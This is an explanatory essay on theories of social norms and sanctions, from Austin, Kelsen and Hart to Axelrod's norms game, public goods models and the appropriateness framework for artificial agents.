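# Sanctions and Social Norms Among Agents: The Appropriateness Framework and Other Sanctioning Theories

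## Norms, conventions and sanctions: the basic terms

A social norm is a standard of conduct in a community, such as waiting one's turn in a shop or keeping one's voice down in a library. People mostly follow norms without much thought, and they tend to react when somebody else breaks one. This reaction is a sanction, an act or utterance that conveys social approval or disapproval of conduct. Examples include frowns, gossip, fines and expulsion. Philosophers, lawyers, economists and psychologists have argued for decades over how norms and sanctions relate. Sanctioning theories tie the two closely, holding that a norm exists where a community predictably approves of some conduct and disapproves of other conduct. A recent version is the appropriateness framework, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial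 intelligence* (2024) and revised in 2026.

### Habits, conventions and norms

Much of what everyone does is neither a convention nor a norm, but only a regularity, meaning a pattern in behaviour. Everyone eats and sleeps, to take two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), and no community had to settle on doing so. Morning tooth-brushing, an example in the same encyclopedia's *Social Norms* (2011), is a little closer to being one, but hardly anyone's reasons for brushing depend on whether the neighbours brush too.

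Driving on the right is different, because Americans could just as well have settled on the left. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account of such cases in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as still arguably the received view. Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people want to match one another and can do so in more than one way. He defined a convention as a pattern of behaviour that almost everyone conforms to and expects the others to conform to, where people's preferences roughly agree and each person wants any one more to conform so long as nearly everyone does. There must also be a rival pattern that they would have favoured in the same way if nearly everyone had followed it. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Later writers have found parts of the definition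 too strict, including the requirement of near-universal conformity.

A convention can form quickly. Guala's *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions* describes an experiment in which players in groups of three each pressed a red or a blue button without talking, and each earned 10 tokens if all three picked the same colour. Of 141 participants, 93 chose red in the first round, perhaps because the red button was on the left, where people tend to look first. Groups that had matched once nearly always went on matching, without any threats, because remembering the last round was enough.

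Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) build their own definition on that memory in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, they define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. This is looser than Lewis's definition because it does not require a coordination problem, so it can also cover how people scold, which they can copy from precedent just as they copy how they drive. Conventions also have a scope, which is the size of the group in which they hold. The scope is narrow for one family's way of celebrating birthdays and generic for the rules of behaviour among strangers in a city.

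The rule of first come, first served in a queue is also partly arbitrary, since people could draw lots or let the most urgent case go first. But a person who pushes into a queue gets served sooner, whereas a driver who switches sides alone risks a crash. Self-interest and the community's interest coincide in a convention but often conflict in a norm, where expecting everyone else to behave may only make cheating more attractive. Guala remarks that hardly any Italians drive on the right because they fear sanctions, and that they would all change sides if the others did, whatever the law. It is much less clear that a queue would survive if nobody reacted to people pushing in.

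Norms also differ from conventions in the expectations behind them. A convention needs only a belief about what other people will do, while a norm also involves a belief about what they ought to do. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, take this point from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who used chess as his example. Chess players share a habit of moving the queen in the same way, but they also criticise anyone who moves it otherwise and accept such criticism of themselves as fair. A norm in this sense can exist even where observers see almost nobody obeying it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik, a people in Uganda, went out alone to avoid sharing their catch. An observer would have seen little sharing, but hunting alone for this reason makes sense only if the hunters recognised a norm of sharing and were evading it.

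The categories overlap. Driving on the right is also the law, and a driver on the wrong side will get honked at and possibly fined. Lewis thought every convention was a socially enforced norm, because failure to conform tends to provoke unfavourable responses. Southwood and Eriksson think he was wrong to merge the two. A rough way to tell conventions from norms in everyday cases is to ask whether the pattern would continue if the sanctions stopped.

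### Who sanctions, and how

Queues are useful for studying sanctions because there is often no official in charge. Scholars usually explain informal order by pointing to close-knit groups whose members can punish one another later, but a queue consists of strangers who will probably never meet again. *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2017) proposes that people are "strong reciprocators", who cooperate with those who cooperate and punish those who do not, even when doing so does not benefit them. *Cutting in Line* (Allon and Hanany, 2012) instead models customers who follow a norm only when it serves them. If these customers meet once, the only order that can hold is first come, first served, and they reject every intruder. If they keep coming back and are patient enough, they can let urgent cases go ahead, because anyone who abuses the privilege risks a return to the strict order for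 everybody.

In the survey *Non-Legal Sanctions*, Panther (1998) distinguishes three sources of control: the other party to a transaction, third parties, and norms that people have internalised. Officials are a fourth source.

Theorists count guilt as a sanction that people impose on themselves, even though it is not an utterance and conveys disapproval to nobody else. They include it because it can have the same effect as other sanctions. Guala points out that shame may reduce a cheat's gain, just as a reproach or a boycott may.

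The victim is the most obvious person to object. In the 1980s the psychologist Stanley Milgram and his colleagues pushed into 129 queues in New York, at places including railway stations and betting shops. *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers* (Jarrett, 2008) reports that people were far more likely to react when the intruder stepped in directly in front of them than when he joined several places ahead, even though the delay was the same. Everyone behind the intruder was a victim, but the job of objecting seems to have fallen to the person directly behind him.

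Third-party punishment is punishment by someone whom the offence did not harm. In *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008) asked fans waiting overnight for good places at a concert to imagine people cutting into the line. The fans were as upset by an intruder who came in behind them as by one who came in ahead, although the one behind did not move them back in the line. This is good evidence of third-party disapproval but weaker evidence of third-party punishment, because telling a real stranger to leave is harder than being annoyed at an imagined one.

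When a steward or a court applies the sanction, enforcement is centralised. When ordinary members act independently, as in most queues, it is decentralised.

Sanctions differ mainly in what they require of the person who uses them. Criticism takes little time and a little courage. Damaging a reputation requires listeners who will pass the story on, though the offender need not be present. A fine requires someone with the power to collect it. Exclusion usually requires other people to join in, since one person's refusal to deal with an offender achieves little if everyone else continues to do so.

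Sanctions can also be positive. Praise, smiles and promotions all convey approval. A community that rewards good conduct has to keep giving rewards for as long as people behave well, but it may never have to carry out a threat of punishment that everyone believes.

Sanctions work only if people recognise them as sanctions, which depends on convention. A hand gesture that is an insult in one country may mean nothing in another. The people who recognise a sanction need not include its target. Leibo and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a friend that the prime minister has behaved inappropriately. The prime minister never hears of it, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers ought to act, and may vote accordingly.

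### A public goods game

Economists study the cost of enforcement with a public goods game, in which contributing helps everyone but costs the contributor more than it returns to them. Suppose four players each have 20 tokens, which they can keep or put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays every player 0.4 tokens, whether or not they contributed. A contributed token therefore returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor.

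If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player receives 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If only one player holds back, the pot holds 60 tokens and everyone receives 24, so the three contributors end with 24 while the free rider has 24 + 20 = 44. Holding back all 20 tokens gains a player 12 whatever the others do, so players who care only about their own tokens will all hold back and each finish with 20 instead of 32.

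Punishment can change the payoffs. After seeing the contributions, each player may spend tokens to reduce another player's holdings, with each token spent removing 3 tokens. Suppose each contributor who punishes spends 3 tokens, which takes 9 from the free rider.

| Contributors who punish | Free rider ends with | Each punisher ends with | Each contributor who stays out ends with | Does free riding still beat 32? |
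|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | – | 24 | Yes |
| 1 | 35 | 21 | 24 | Yes |
| 2 | 26 | 21 | 24 | No |
| 3 | 17 | 21 | – | No |

A free rider who expects two or three punishers would do better to contribute. One punisher is too few, because free riding would still earn 35 tokens, compared with 32 for contributing. If all three contributors are ready to punish, any one of them can therefore stay out, save 3 tokens, and still leave enough punishers to deter free riding. This is second-order free riding, which means enjoying the order that punishment brings while leaving its cost to others. But all three contributors can reason the same way, and if they all stay out, the free rider keeps 44 tokens.

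In a single round, the contributions have already been made by the time anyone punishes, so a punisher just ends up with 21 tokens instead of 24. Over several rounds, punishing can leave the punisher better off. If spending 3 tokens gets the free rider to contribute, each contributor receives 32 in the next round instead of 24, a gain of 8. But this gives a player a reason to punish only if her 3 tokens make the difference, and nothing in the game determines which two of the three contributors should act. One player could do it alone by spending 5 tokens, which would cut the free rider to 29, but she would finish the round with 19, less than if nobody had contributed.

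Punishment also wastes tokens when it is used. With three punishers, the group ends up with 17 + 21 + 21 + 21 = 80 tokens, the same total as if nobody had contributed to the pot. The group benefits only in later rounds, or when the expectation of punishment deters free riding.

An obvious remedy is a metanorm, a norm that calls for punishing those who fail to punish. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social norms points out, this moves the problem up a level, since someone must then bear the burden of enforcing the metanorm. Theorists have proposed other solutions, which make up much of the formal work on norms.

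The game has no third-party punishment, because all three contributors are victims of the free rider. It also treats a sanction only as a loss of tokens, so it would not capture the remark about the prime minister, where no tokens change hands.

### Two kinds of artificial agent

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. At each step it takes in data about its surroundings, selects an action and receives a number. Over many repetitions, its learning rule makes the actions that led to higher totals more frequent. The designer decides what earns reward. If tokens are the reward in the game above, a sanction is a lower number, and an agent that learns well should end up contributing when free riding brings 26 and free riding when it brings 35. A frown has no effect unless the designer attaches a number to it or it precedes losses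 so reliably that the agent learns to treat it as a warning. Lost access can also work as a sanction, because an agent shut out by the others earns nothing in the rounds it misses. Leibo and colleagues argue that standard agents of this type have difficulty learning norms by observation. Seeing another agent lose tokens does not in itself change the observer's reward.

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions from a prompt, its memory and what it observes. The model has learned from a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next. The surrounding program describes the situation in words, asks what the agent does, carries out the answer, and adds the result to the next prompt. Here a sanction can be a message. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent playing Alice, who is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple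 and a banana on a table. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. Add a memory that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, and she probably eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden should weigh more heavily still, and would come up in many more situations. They offer this as an illustration of the mechanism, without measurements. A rebuke that works in this way lasts only as long as it stays in the prompt or the program retrieves it from memory, unless someone trains the model further. (Developers do use reinforcement learning to train language models, so the two kinds of agent are less separate than their names suggest.)

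A marketplace can suspend a language-model agent's account, or an operator can revoke its passwords. Losing access prevents the agent from doing more harm there, whether or not it affects the agent's later choices. It counts as a sanction, rather than just a restriction, only if it conveys disapproval to the agent, to other agents, or to the people who run them.

This raises the philosophical question of whether norms consist of sanctions or exist independently and are merely protected by them. It also raises the practical question of whether sanctions can make artificial agents comply with norms, which the answer to the first question does not settle.

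## Is a norm nothing more than a pattern of sanctions?

Someone who explains a queue by saying that people shout at anyone who pushes in may be making a claim about definition, that the norm consists of such reactions and a community without them would have no norm of queueing. The claim may instead be about cause, that people wait their turn because they fear the shouting. Or it may only be about evidence, that a visitor could discover the norm by noticing whom people shout at. Each of these claims can be true without the others. For example, shouting could reveal the norm, or make people follow it, without being what the norm consists of. Most of the philosophical argument concerns definition, and much of it began in legal philosophy, because the threats are easiest to see in law.

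### Commands backed by threats

The English jurist John Austin gave the plainest version of the view. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), he argues that every law is a kind of command, and that a command is a wish expressed by someone with the power and the purpose to harm anyone who disregards it. The harm is the sanction, and having a duty just means being liable to it. A command becomes a law when it covers a class of acts. For example, telling a servant to always get up at six lays down a rule, while telling him to get up at six tomorrow is a particular command.

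Unlike Locke and Bentham, Austin did not count rewards as sanctions, because nobody would say that the offer of a reward obliges a person to earn it. He also thought that even the smallest chance of the smallest threatened harm was enough to create a duty.

Austin considered social norms laws only by analogy. He called them laws set by general opinion, and his examples included the code of honour among gentlemen and barristers' contempt for colleagues who fawned on attorneys. An indefinite crowd cannot issue a command, but its members can share an aversion to some kind of conduct. This makes it likely that one of them will make an offender suffer, though nobody can say in advance which one. Austin's account is already close to a modern sanctioning theory and includes decentralised enforcement.

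The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen kept the sanction but made it part of what a legal norm prescribes. In his *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), a legal norm stipulates, for example, that if someone steals, a judge ought to punish him. Paulson, in *Hans Kelsen as Outliner*, traces this theory to a 1911 treatise in which Kelsen tried to rid legal norms of imperatives but left one, addressed to officials.

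The sanction is thus part of what the norm prescribes, whether or not anyone expects it to happen, so the rule against theft still binds a thief who escapes. Kelsen called this binding force the norm's validity and distinguished it from efficacy, which is whether people obey the norm and officials apply it. A bandit's demand for cash may be highly effective, but it lacks the validity of a judge's order. The order is valid because a statute authorises the judge, a constitution authorises the statute, and people presuppose a "basic norm" that they ought to follow the first constitution. Validity still requires some efficacy, because norms lose their validity if the whole legal order stops working, and a single rule can lapse if everyone ignores it for long enough.

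Although Kelsen made sanctions essential to law, his theory counts against the idea that norms are nothing more than sanctions. He noted that a legal sanction is the same sort of act as the wrongs it is meant to prevent. A gang that locks a man in a cell is kidnapping him, but a court can lawfully do the same because a norm authorises it. Sanctions therefore cannot explain what a norm is, since we need a norm to tell which acts are sanctions. Kelsen also limited his claim about sanctions to law. On his account, the moral norm against killing requires only that people not kill. Neighbours may ostracise a murderer, but the moral order does not prescribe or organise their reaction.

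### The gunman and the traffic light

Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) contains the best-known attack on Austin. In the chapter "Laws, Commands, and Orders", Hart builds roughly Austin's theory, expecting it to fail. He starts with a gunman who tells a bank clerk to hand over the money or be shot, then adds what the scene needs to resemble a criminal statute. The orders must cover kinds of conduct and classes of people, and the threat must persist after the gunman has left the room. Most people must obey most of the time, and whoever gives the orders must be supreme at home and independent of foreign powers.

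Hart shows this failure in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* by pointing out that the clerk was obliged to hand over the money but had no obligation to do so. "Obliged" describes the clerk's beliefs and motives. He expected to be shot, so he gave in. An obligation does not depend on anyone's state of mind, so a man called up for military service has an obligation to report even if he is certain he will never be caught.

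Austin could answer that he had defined duty by the actual chance of suffering, whatever the person feared. Hart replies with the case of a man who has fled the country or bribed the police. It makes sense to say that this man had an obligation to report but no chance of being punished. Austin's definition would make that a contradiction, even though it requires only a very small chance of punishment. The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues, in *Was Austin Right after All?*, that the contrast between being obliged and having an obligation supports less than people commonly think. A habit of English speech is weak evidence about the nature of law, but the case of the bribed police is stronger, because it would raise the same problem for Austin's definition in a language with only one word for both ideas.

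Hart's deeper objection is that describing a rule as a pattern of sanctions leaves out how people who accept the rule see it. He imagines an observer who watches a traffic signal and learns that cars usually stop when it turns red. The same observer could learn which acts bring punishment in a society and live there safely. But he would see the red light only as a sign that drivers will stop, while the drivers treat it as a reason to stop. Likewise, people who accept a rule regard a breach as a reason for hostility, not just a sign that hostility will follow. Hart calls this the internal point of view. If "that was wrong" only meant "people will punish that", someone who asked why he had been punished could only be told that it was going to happen.

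In *Sovereign and Subject*, Hart describes the internal point of view as a critical attitude rather than a feeling. Chess players show this attitude when someone moves a queen wrongly. A swindler who feels no pressure to pay his rent still has an obligation to pay it.

The same chapter describes an imaginary king, Rex, whose subjects obey his threats without holding any view about whether they should. When Rex dies, nobody has yet formed a habit of obeying his son. In a real monarchy, the son's first order can be law at once because people already accept a rule of succession, whereas they could not work out whom to obey next from a record of past punishments.

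Hart still gave sanctions a role. Criticism is a sanction in the broad sense, and Hart thought that people speak of an obligation, rather than mere etiquette, when the social pressure behind a rule is serious. He also thought that in a small society without officials, those who conform only from fear must be a minority, or there would be too little pressure for them to fear. He objected to treating this pressure as merely an event that follows certain acts. His objection leaves open how people come to accept rules. *The Internal Point of View as a Rational Choice?* argues that a theory of self-interested choice might explain this, which would support the causal claim about sanctions but not the claim that a norm is by definition a pattern of sanctions.

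### Wills, fines and taxes

Some rules are not backed by a threat of punishment. English law requires two witnesses for a will, but a person who finds only one commits no offence. The only consequence is that the will is void. A defender of Austin might call this disappointing result the sanction. Hart replies in *The Variety of Laws* that a rule against assault would still be intelligible if Parliament abolished the penalty, whereas nothing would be left of the witness rule if a will with one witness were just as good as a will with two. The witness rule is like the rule that a ball must go between the posts to score, since players are not punished for missing.

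Kelsen could instead treat such rules as clauses in a long instruction to officials: if a will has two witnesses, and the executor refuses to pay the legacies in it, punish the executor. Hart grants that one can rewrite the law this way, just as one could rewrite the rules of cricket as instructions to the umpire and the scorer. But players use the rules to work out for themselves what to do, and most citizens use the law in the same way. Kelsen's version suits a "bad man" who only wants to know what will happen to him, but it is much less useful to a puzzled man who would gladly do what is required if somebody told him what it was.

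Hart's comparison of a fine with a tax also affects how sanctions can be used as evidence of norms. Both take money by order of an official, but only the fine marks a breach. The distinction can blur in practice, because when inflation makes a fine trivial, people may pay it cheerfully and carry on, much as they would with a tax. An observer who saw only the payments could not tell a fine from a tax, and would need to know whether anybody thought the payer had done wrong.

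### A society of angels

These objections concern individual rules. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a whole legal system could also exist without coercion, in a thought experiment quoted in Adams's *Coercive Law*. He imagined rational beings who have more than enough reason to obey the law regardless of penalties. Their legislators would not enact penalties, yet Raz thought everyone would still recognise the system as law. He did not think human beings could live like this. *Societies of Angels and Non-Coercive Legal Systems* (Tamanaha, 2021) explains that even morally perfect angels would have a use for law, because they would still have to settle disputes and coordinate their actions, for example by all driving on the same side of the road.

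Kenneth Himma replied in 2020 that a legal system must back at least some of its rules with sanctions, because the function of law is to keep the peace among self-interested people who compete for scarce goods. Adams doubts that law as such has such a function. He says criminal law may be the most typical part of a legal system, but a system without it can still be legal, just as a bowl of oranges and pears is still a fruit bowl even if apples are the most typical fruit. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, finds it difficult to see what in human legal practice could support conclusions about angels, whose psychology is so different from ours. This is a fair complaint, because the thought experiment works only on readers who already agree that the angels' system counts as law.

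Schauer grants that law without coercion is possible in theory, as *How to Explain Things with Force* notes, but holds that coercion is everywhere in actual law and central to how people experience it. New Rambler Review's *Coercion and the Law* quotes his view that the most visible aspect of law may be how often it insists on obedience, whatever people's own interests or judgement. In a passage that Jotwell quotes, he adds that it may often be more valuable to study something's typical features than its necessary ones. *The Force of Law* (Schauer, 2014) also argues that coercion does more than internalised obedience to distinguish law from society's other rules. Adams remarks that one way to win an argument is to change the subject, and Schauer does change it, from what law must be to what it is usually like and why people comply. Data are relevant to that second subject, unlike the angels.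 In *Understanding the Force of Law* (2016), the psychologist Tom Tyler disputes Schauer's reading of the data.

### Five accounts of social norms

Social norms have no statute book, so defining them by sanctions looks more promising than defining laws that way. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod wrote that a norm exists in so far as most people in a group behave alike and those caught behaving otherwise often get punished. Both the conduct and the punishment can be counted, which suited the computer simulation he went on to describe. The definition also makes the existence of a norm a matter of degree.

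In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), the sociologist James Coleman defines a norm by who has the right to control an action. A norm exists when that socially defined right is "held not by the actor but by others". If a dinner party has a norm against smoking, the other guests have a say in whether a smoker lights up. They can exercise that right by punishing the smoker or in other ways, or they can let the matter pass.

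The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm by what people prefer and expect. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know of it and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). They may also believe that those others are ready to punish violations, but the definition does not require this. Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist even when nobody follows it, if the conditions are not met.

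*Explaining Norms* (Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood, 2013) leaves sanctions out of the definition of a norm altogether. In its account, which comes closest to Hart's, a norm exists in a group when a significant proportion of the members hold the relevant normative attitudes, such as the judgement that one must not smoke at dinner, and a significant proportion know that the others hold them. Such attitudes dispose people to object to offenders, but the objections are consequences of the norm and not part of it.

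The social theorist Jon Elster put emotion at the centre of his account of norms. In *The Cement of Society* (1989), he argued that other people's approval and disapproval help to sustain social norms, as does the shame or embarrassment a person feels at the prospect of breaking them. He later described material penalties largely as ways of conveying contempt, which would explain why a small one can hurt so much. He also saw that fear of sanctions could not be the whole explanation. Someone might disapprove of a norm-breaker to avoid disapproval for staying silent, but people rarely extend this chain of sanctions more than a step or two, so somebody in it must be disapproving for another reason.

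### Three test cases

Suppose that nobody in a certain town has ever heckled at a funeral, although everyone would be appalled if someone did. Suppose also that a school bully hits anyone who sits on a particular bench, and that the other pupils avoid it but think he has no right to it. Finally, suppose that a hiker carries her litter home even though nobody is around for miles. Most people would say that the town has a norm against heckling at funerals, that the school has no norm about the bench, and that the hiker is following a norm, but the accounts do not all agree.

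| Account | Funeral | Bench | Litter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | A rule of opinion, if someone would probably retaliate | A law in the proper sense | No duty if there is no chance of harm |
| Kelsen, if each rule were a statute | Valid | Not valid if only the bully made it | Valid, though nobody can apply it |
| Hart | Norm | No norm; the pupils are merely obliged | Norm |
| Axelrod | Unclear, with no offenders to punish | Norm | Norm, but it does not explain her conduct |
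| Coleman | Norm | No norm, unless the pupils grant him the right | Norm that others cannot enforce |
| Bicchieri | Norm, if people's preferences are conditional | No norm | Social norm only if her preference is conditional |
| Brennan and colleagues | Norm | No norm | Norm |
| Elster | Norm | No norm, since the pupils feel fear and not shame | More a moral norm than a social one |

Austin would count the bully's rule about the bench as a law properly so called. He says the same of the rules that a patron imposes on his hangers-on, although they are not part of the law of the land, because a definite person lays them down and can make others suffer for disobedience. Axelrod's definition also counts the bully's rule as a norm, since pupils usually keep off the bench and get hit when they do not. This may be harmless in a simulation where all that matters is whether a pattern lasts, but as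 an account of norms it misses the difference between the bully and a community, which Coleman captures by referring to rights. But a right is already a normative notion, so Coleman explains one kind of norm by another, much as Kelsen did.

The funeral objection is easier to answer. Axelrod could say that people would punish a heckler, not that they often do. Austin's account of general opinion already works this way, because it depends on what is likely to happen to an offender. Kelsen required only that a breach be possible, since there is no point in prescribing what people cannot help doing. The case raises a different problem for Bicchieri. If the townspeople would keep quiet at funerals whatever others did or expected, their silence is not a social norm by her definition, even if a heckler would shock them.

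She would say the same of a hiker who would carry her litter home even if everyone else dropped theirs and nobody minded. Elster similarly thought that social norms influence people mainly when others can see them, while moral norms and guilt also influence people who are alone. Both are probably right that motives differ, and that a hiker who carries her litter home because others expect it would change her habits sooner if those expectations changed. But the town may have a single rule about litter that people follow for different reasons. It seems odd to say that these people are following different norms, and Brennan and colleagues do not have to say so.

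Their account has trouble with a case in which the bully from the bench story leaves the school. The pupils still avoid the bench the next year, because each privately thinks the rule is silly but believes the others take it seriously. For Bicchieri this can be a social norm, since the pupils have the right expectations and act on them. Under the definition in *Explaining Norms* there is no norm, because hardly anyone holds the attitude that everyone attributes to everyone else. Bicchieri's answer better explains why the pupils stay off the bench and why the rule might collapse quickly if they talked about it, but the definition in *Explaining Norms* preserves the idea that they have all made a mistake.

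A sanctioning theory can handle most of these cases if a norm requires only that a community be disposed to disapprove of some conduct, not that anyone has actually been penalised. This covers the funeral, and also the hiker's litter, because people would disapprove if they knew. It excludes the bully, because the community does not share his view of the bench. The remaining difficulty is what "disapprove" means. If it means judging that somebody has done wrong, the theory relies on the normative attitudes it was supposed to replace. If it means only giving a signal that people have learned to recognise, which is closer to the appropriateness framework's reliance on precedent, the theory still needs a way to distinguish that signal from the bully's blow.

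People's reactions to an act can be evidence of a norm even if they don't define what a norm is. A visitor to the school who saw a pupil hit for sitting on the bench could not tell from the blow alone whether the pupil had broken a norm. She could learn a good deal by staying to see whether the pupil apologised and whether the bystanders sided with the boy who hit him.

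## Models of why anyone would pay to punish

In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that some norms exist because they solve a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if nobody did. In one of her examples, two gunners at separate posts face an enemy advance. If both stay, they will probably hold it off, and if both run, the enemy will overtake them. If only one runs, that gunner will get away and the other will probably die. Each therefore has reason to run, but a norm against desertion, backed by penalties, can make staying the better choice for both.

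Ullmann-Margalit called her account a rational reconstruction, meaning it shows what a norm would do for people in such a situation, not how they came to have it. An army can also pay officers to punish deserters. Where nobody has that job, enforcement is subject to second-order free riding, as in the public goods game. Later models try to explain how punishers could survive despite this free riding.

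### Axelrod's norms game

Axelrod's 1986 simulation has 20 agents with two inherited traits. Boldness is the highest chance of being seen that an agent will accept when it offends. Vengefulness is the probability that it punishes an offence it sees. Each trait starts at one of eight values from 0 to 1, chosen at random.

In each round, every agent gets one opportunity to offend. The computer first draws a number S between 0 and 1, which is the chance that each other agent will see the offence, and the agent offends if its boldness is greater than S. An agent that offends gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1. Each witness then decides whether to punish. Each punishment takes 9 points from the offender and 2 from the punisher.

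An offence therefore brings a net gain on average only if 9 times the expected number of punishers is less than 3, so that number must be below one third. If the other agents have an average vengefulness V, the number is 19 × S × V. Offending then brings a net gain only if S is below 1/57, or just under 2%, when every witness punishes, and below about 12% when witnesses punish one time in seven.

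After four rounds, the computer adds up the points and creates a new generation. Agents that score at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Random mutations occasionally change a copy's traits. This process can represent reproduction or people imitating whoever is doing well.

At first bold agents lose many points because many agents are vengeful. But punishers lose points too. If all the others offended at every opportunity, a fully vengeful agent would see about half of their 19 offences in each round and lose 19 points by punishing them, or 76 points in a generation. An agent that ignored the offences would keep those points and benefit just as much from any deterrence. Vengefulness therefore declines, and boldness becomes an advantage again.

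Axelrod ran this game five times for 100 generations each and got three different outcomes, but concluded that the norm would eventually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the program and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had expected.

### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod then added a metanorm. If an agent sees an offence and lets it pass, each of the 18 remaining agents has the same chance S of noticing. Those who notice may punish the lenient agent, again losing 2 points to make their target lose 9. Letting an offence pass still saves 2 points, but it now carries an expected loss of 9 × 18 × S × V. If everyone is fully vengeful (V = 1), punishing loses fewer points on average whenever S is above 1/81, or about 1.2%. The norm became established in all five of Axelrod's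 runs, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent offences if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

The metanorm does not face a free-rider problem of its own because Axelrod used one trait to set how readily an agent punishes both offenders and those who fail to punish them. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm could hardly last without this link, since agents could then obey it and punish offenders while leaving others to punish the lenient. They also quote an earlier remark that people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom at those who fail to complain about him.

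Their longer runs and altered versions of the metanorms game produced very different results:

| Version of the metanorms game | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Axelrod's settings, 100 generations | Established in nearly every run |
| Axelrod's settings, up to a million generations | Usually collapsed in the end |
| One tenth of the mutation rate | Collapsed sooner, and recovered less often |
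| Punishing the lenient costs both sides one tenth as much | Collapsed quickly and stayed collapsed |
| An offence earns 10 points instead of 3 | Established in almost every run |
| Agents reproduce by winning random pairwise contests | Collapsed quickly and almost always |

The collapse starts once the norm has succeeded and hardly anyone offends. Vengefulness then makes no difference to an agent's score, so it can drift downwards by chance. The few remaining offences are those that others are unlikely to see, and an agent who ignores one is equally unlikely to get caught. A larger temptation helps because it keeps some agents offending at higher values of S, where witnesses who do nothing run a real risk of getting caught.

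The norm collapses quickly in the version with milder penalties for leniency, which are probably closer to how people treat colleagues who keep quiet. The objection that a million generations has no counterpart in any human community therefore does not apply to that version. Galan and Izquierdo also reply to the objection that nothing in the model fixes how much real time a generation represents.

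### Cooperation, or anything else

In many earlier models, cooperators could respond to a free rider only by ceasing to cooperate, which also hurt everyone still contributing. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that in these models, cooperation among unrelated people is unlikely in groups larger than about 10. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) let members punish individual offenders instead. They found that punishers could persist alongside free riders if one person gained more from everyone's cooperation than they would lose by coercing all the others alone, a condition that is hard to meet in a large group.

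Their other solution was a "moralistic" strategy, whose followers obey the rule, punish those who break it, and also punish anyone who fails to punish. A simplified version of the argument needs only four quantities. Let n be the size of the group, c the cost of obeying the rule, k the cost of punishing one person, and p the loss from each punishment received. If everyone else follows the moralistic strategy, obeying is worthwhile when

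(n − 1)p > c,

and punishing an offender is worthwhile when

(n − 2)p > k,

since everyone except the offender and the shirker will punish the shirker. Whether the rule does the group any good appears in neither condition.

In a hypothetical village of five families, custom requires each family to burn 4 sacks of grain a year. Fining another family takes 2 sacks from it and costs the fining family 1. A family that refuses to burn its grain saves 4 sacks but loses 8 in fines from the other four families. A family that burns its grain but won't fine a refuser saves 1 sack but loses 6 in fines from the remaining three. So every family burns its grain, no family is ever fined, and the village destroys 20 sacks a year without any benefit.

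Now suppose the 4 sacks pay for work on a drainage ditch, and each family's work brings each of the other four a benefit worth 2 sacks. If all five do the work, each family gains 8 sacks and spends 4. But each family's incentives are unchanged, because it benefits from the others' work whether or not it does its own.

The difference matters only if families act together. Suppose three of them stop burning grain and stop imposing fines, and the other two each fine each rebel once a year. A rebel family loses 4 sacks, no more than it used to burn. A loyal family burns 4 sacks and spends 3 on fines, but would lose only 2 if it joined the rebels. The custom therefore collapses, and everyone is better off. Three families could wreck the ditch in the same way, but they have no reason to, because all of them would be poorer. This gives some reason to hope that harmful norms are easier to get rid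 of than useful ones, provided people can find out what their neighbours privately think and can trust them to act at the same time.

### Cooperation among strangers

The families in the village know one another, but Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) models a community whose members play a prisoner's dilemma in changing pairs and may never meet the same partner again. In one example, they can sustain cooperation even though each knows only what happened in his own encounters.

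*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes a model in which everyone begins by cooperating, but anyone who meets a cheat cheats everyone they meet from then on. Their victims do the same, so cheating spreads until it reaches the first cheat's future partners. The number of cheats can at most double in each round, so reaching everyone takes at least 10 rounds in a community of 1,000 and at least 20 in a community of a million. If people care enough about future rounds, the threat of this collapse outweighs the gain from cheating once.

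Punishing people by cheating them is a clever answer to second-order free riding because it requires no sacrifice from the punishers. In a prisoner's dilemma, cheating is the more profitable choice in any single meeting. But the punishment falls mostly on people who have done nothing wrong, and they cannot tell whether the other player cheated out of disapproval or greed.

The free-rider problem also returns in another form. A patient victim may prefer to keep cooperating, since retaliating would hasten the collapse of a community she still benefits from. Glenn Ellison solved this problem in 1994 by having the community return to cooperation from time to time. He made the punishment just mild enough that nobody gains or loses by starting a collapse. Once a collapse has begun, cheating is the better choice because others are already cheating. Returning to cooperation also prevents a single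 mistake from ending it permanently.

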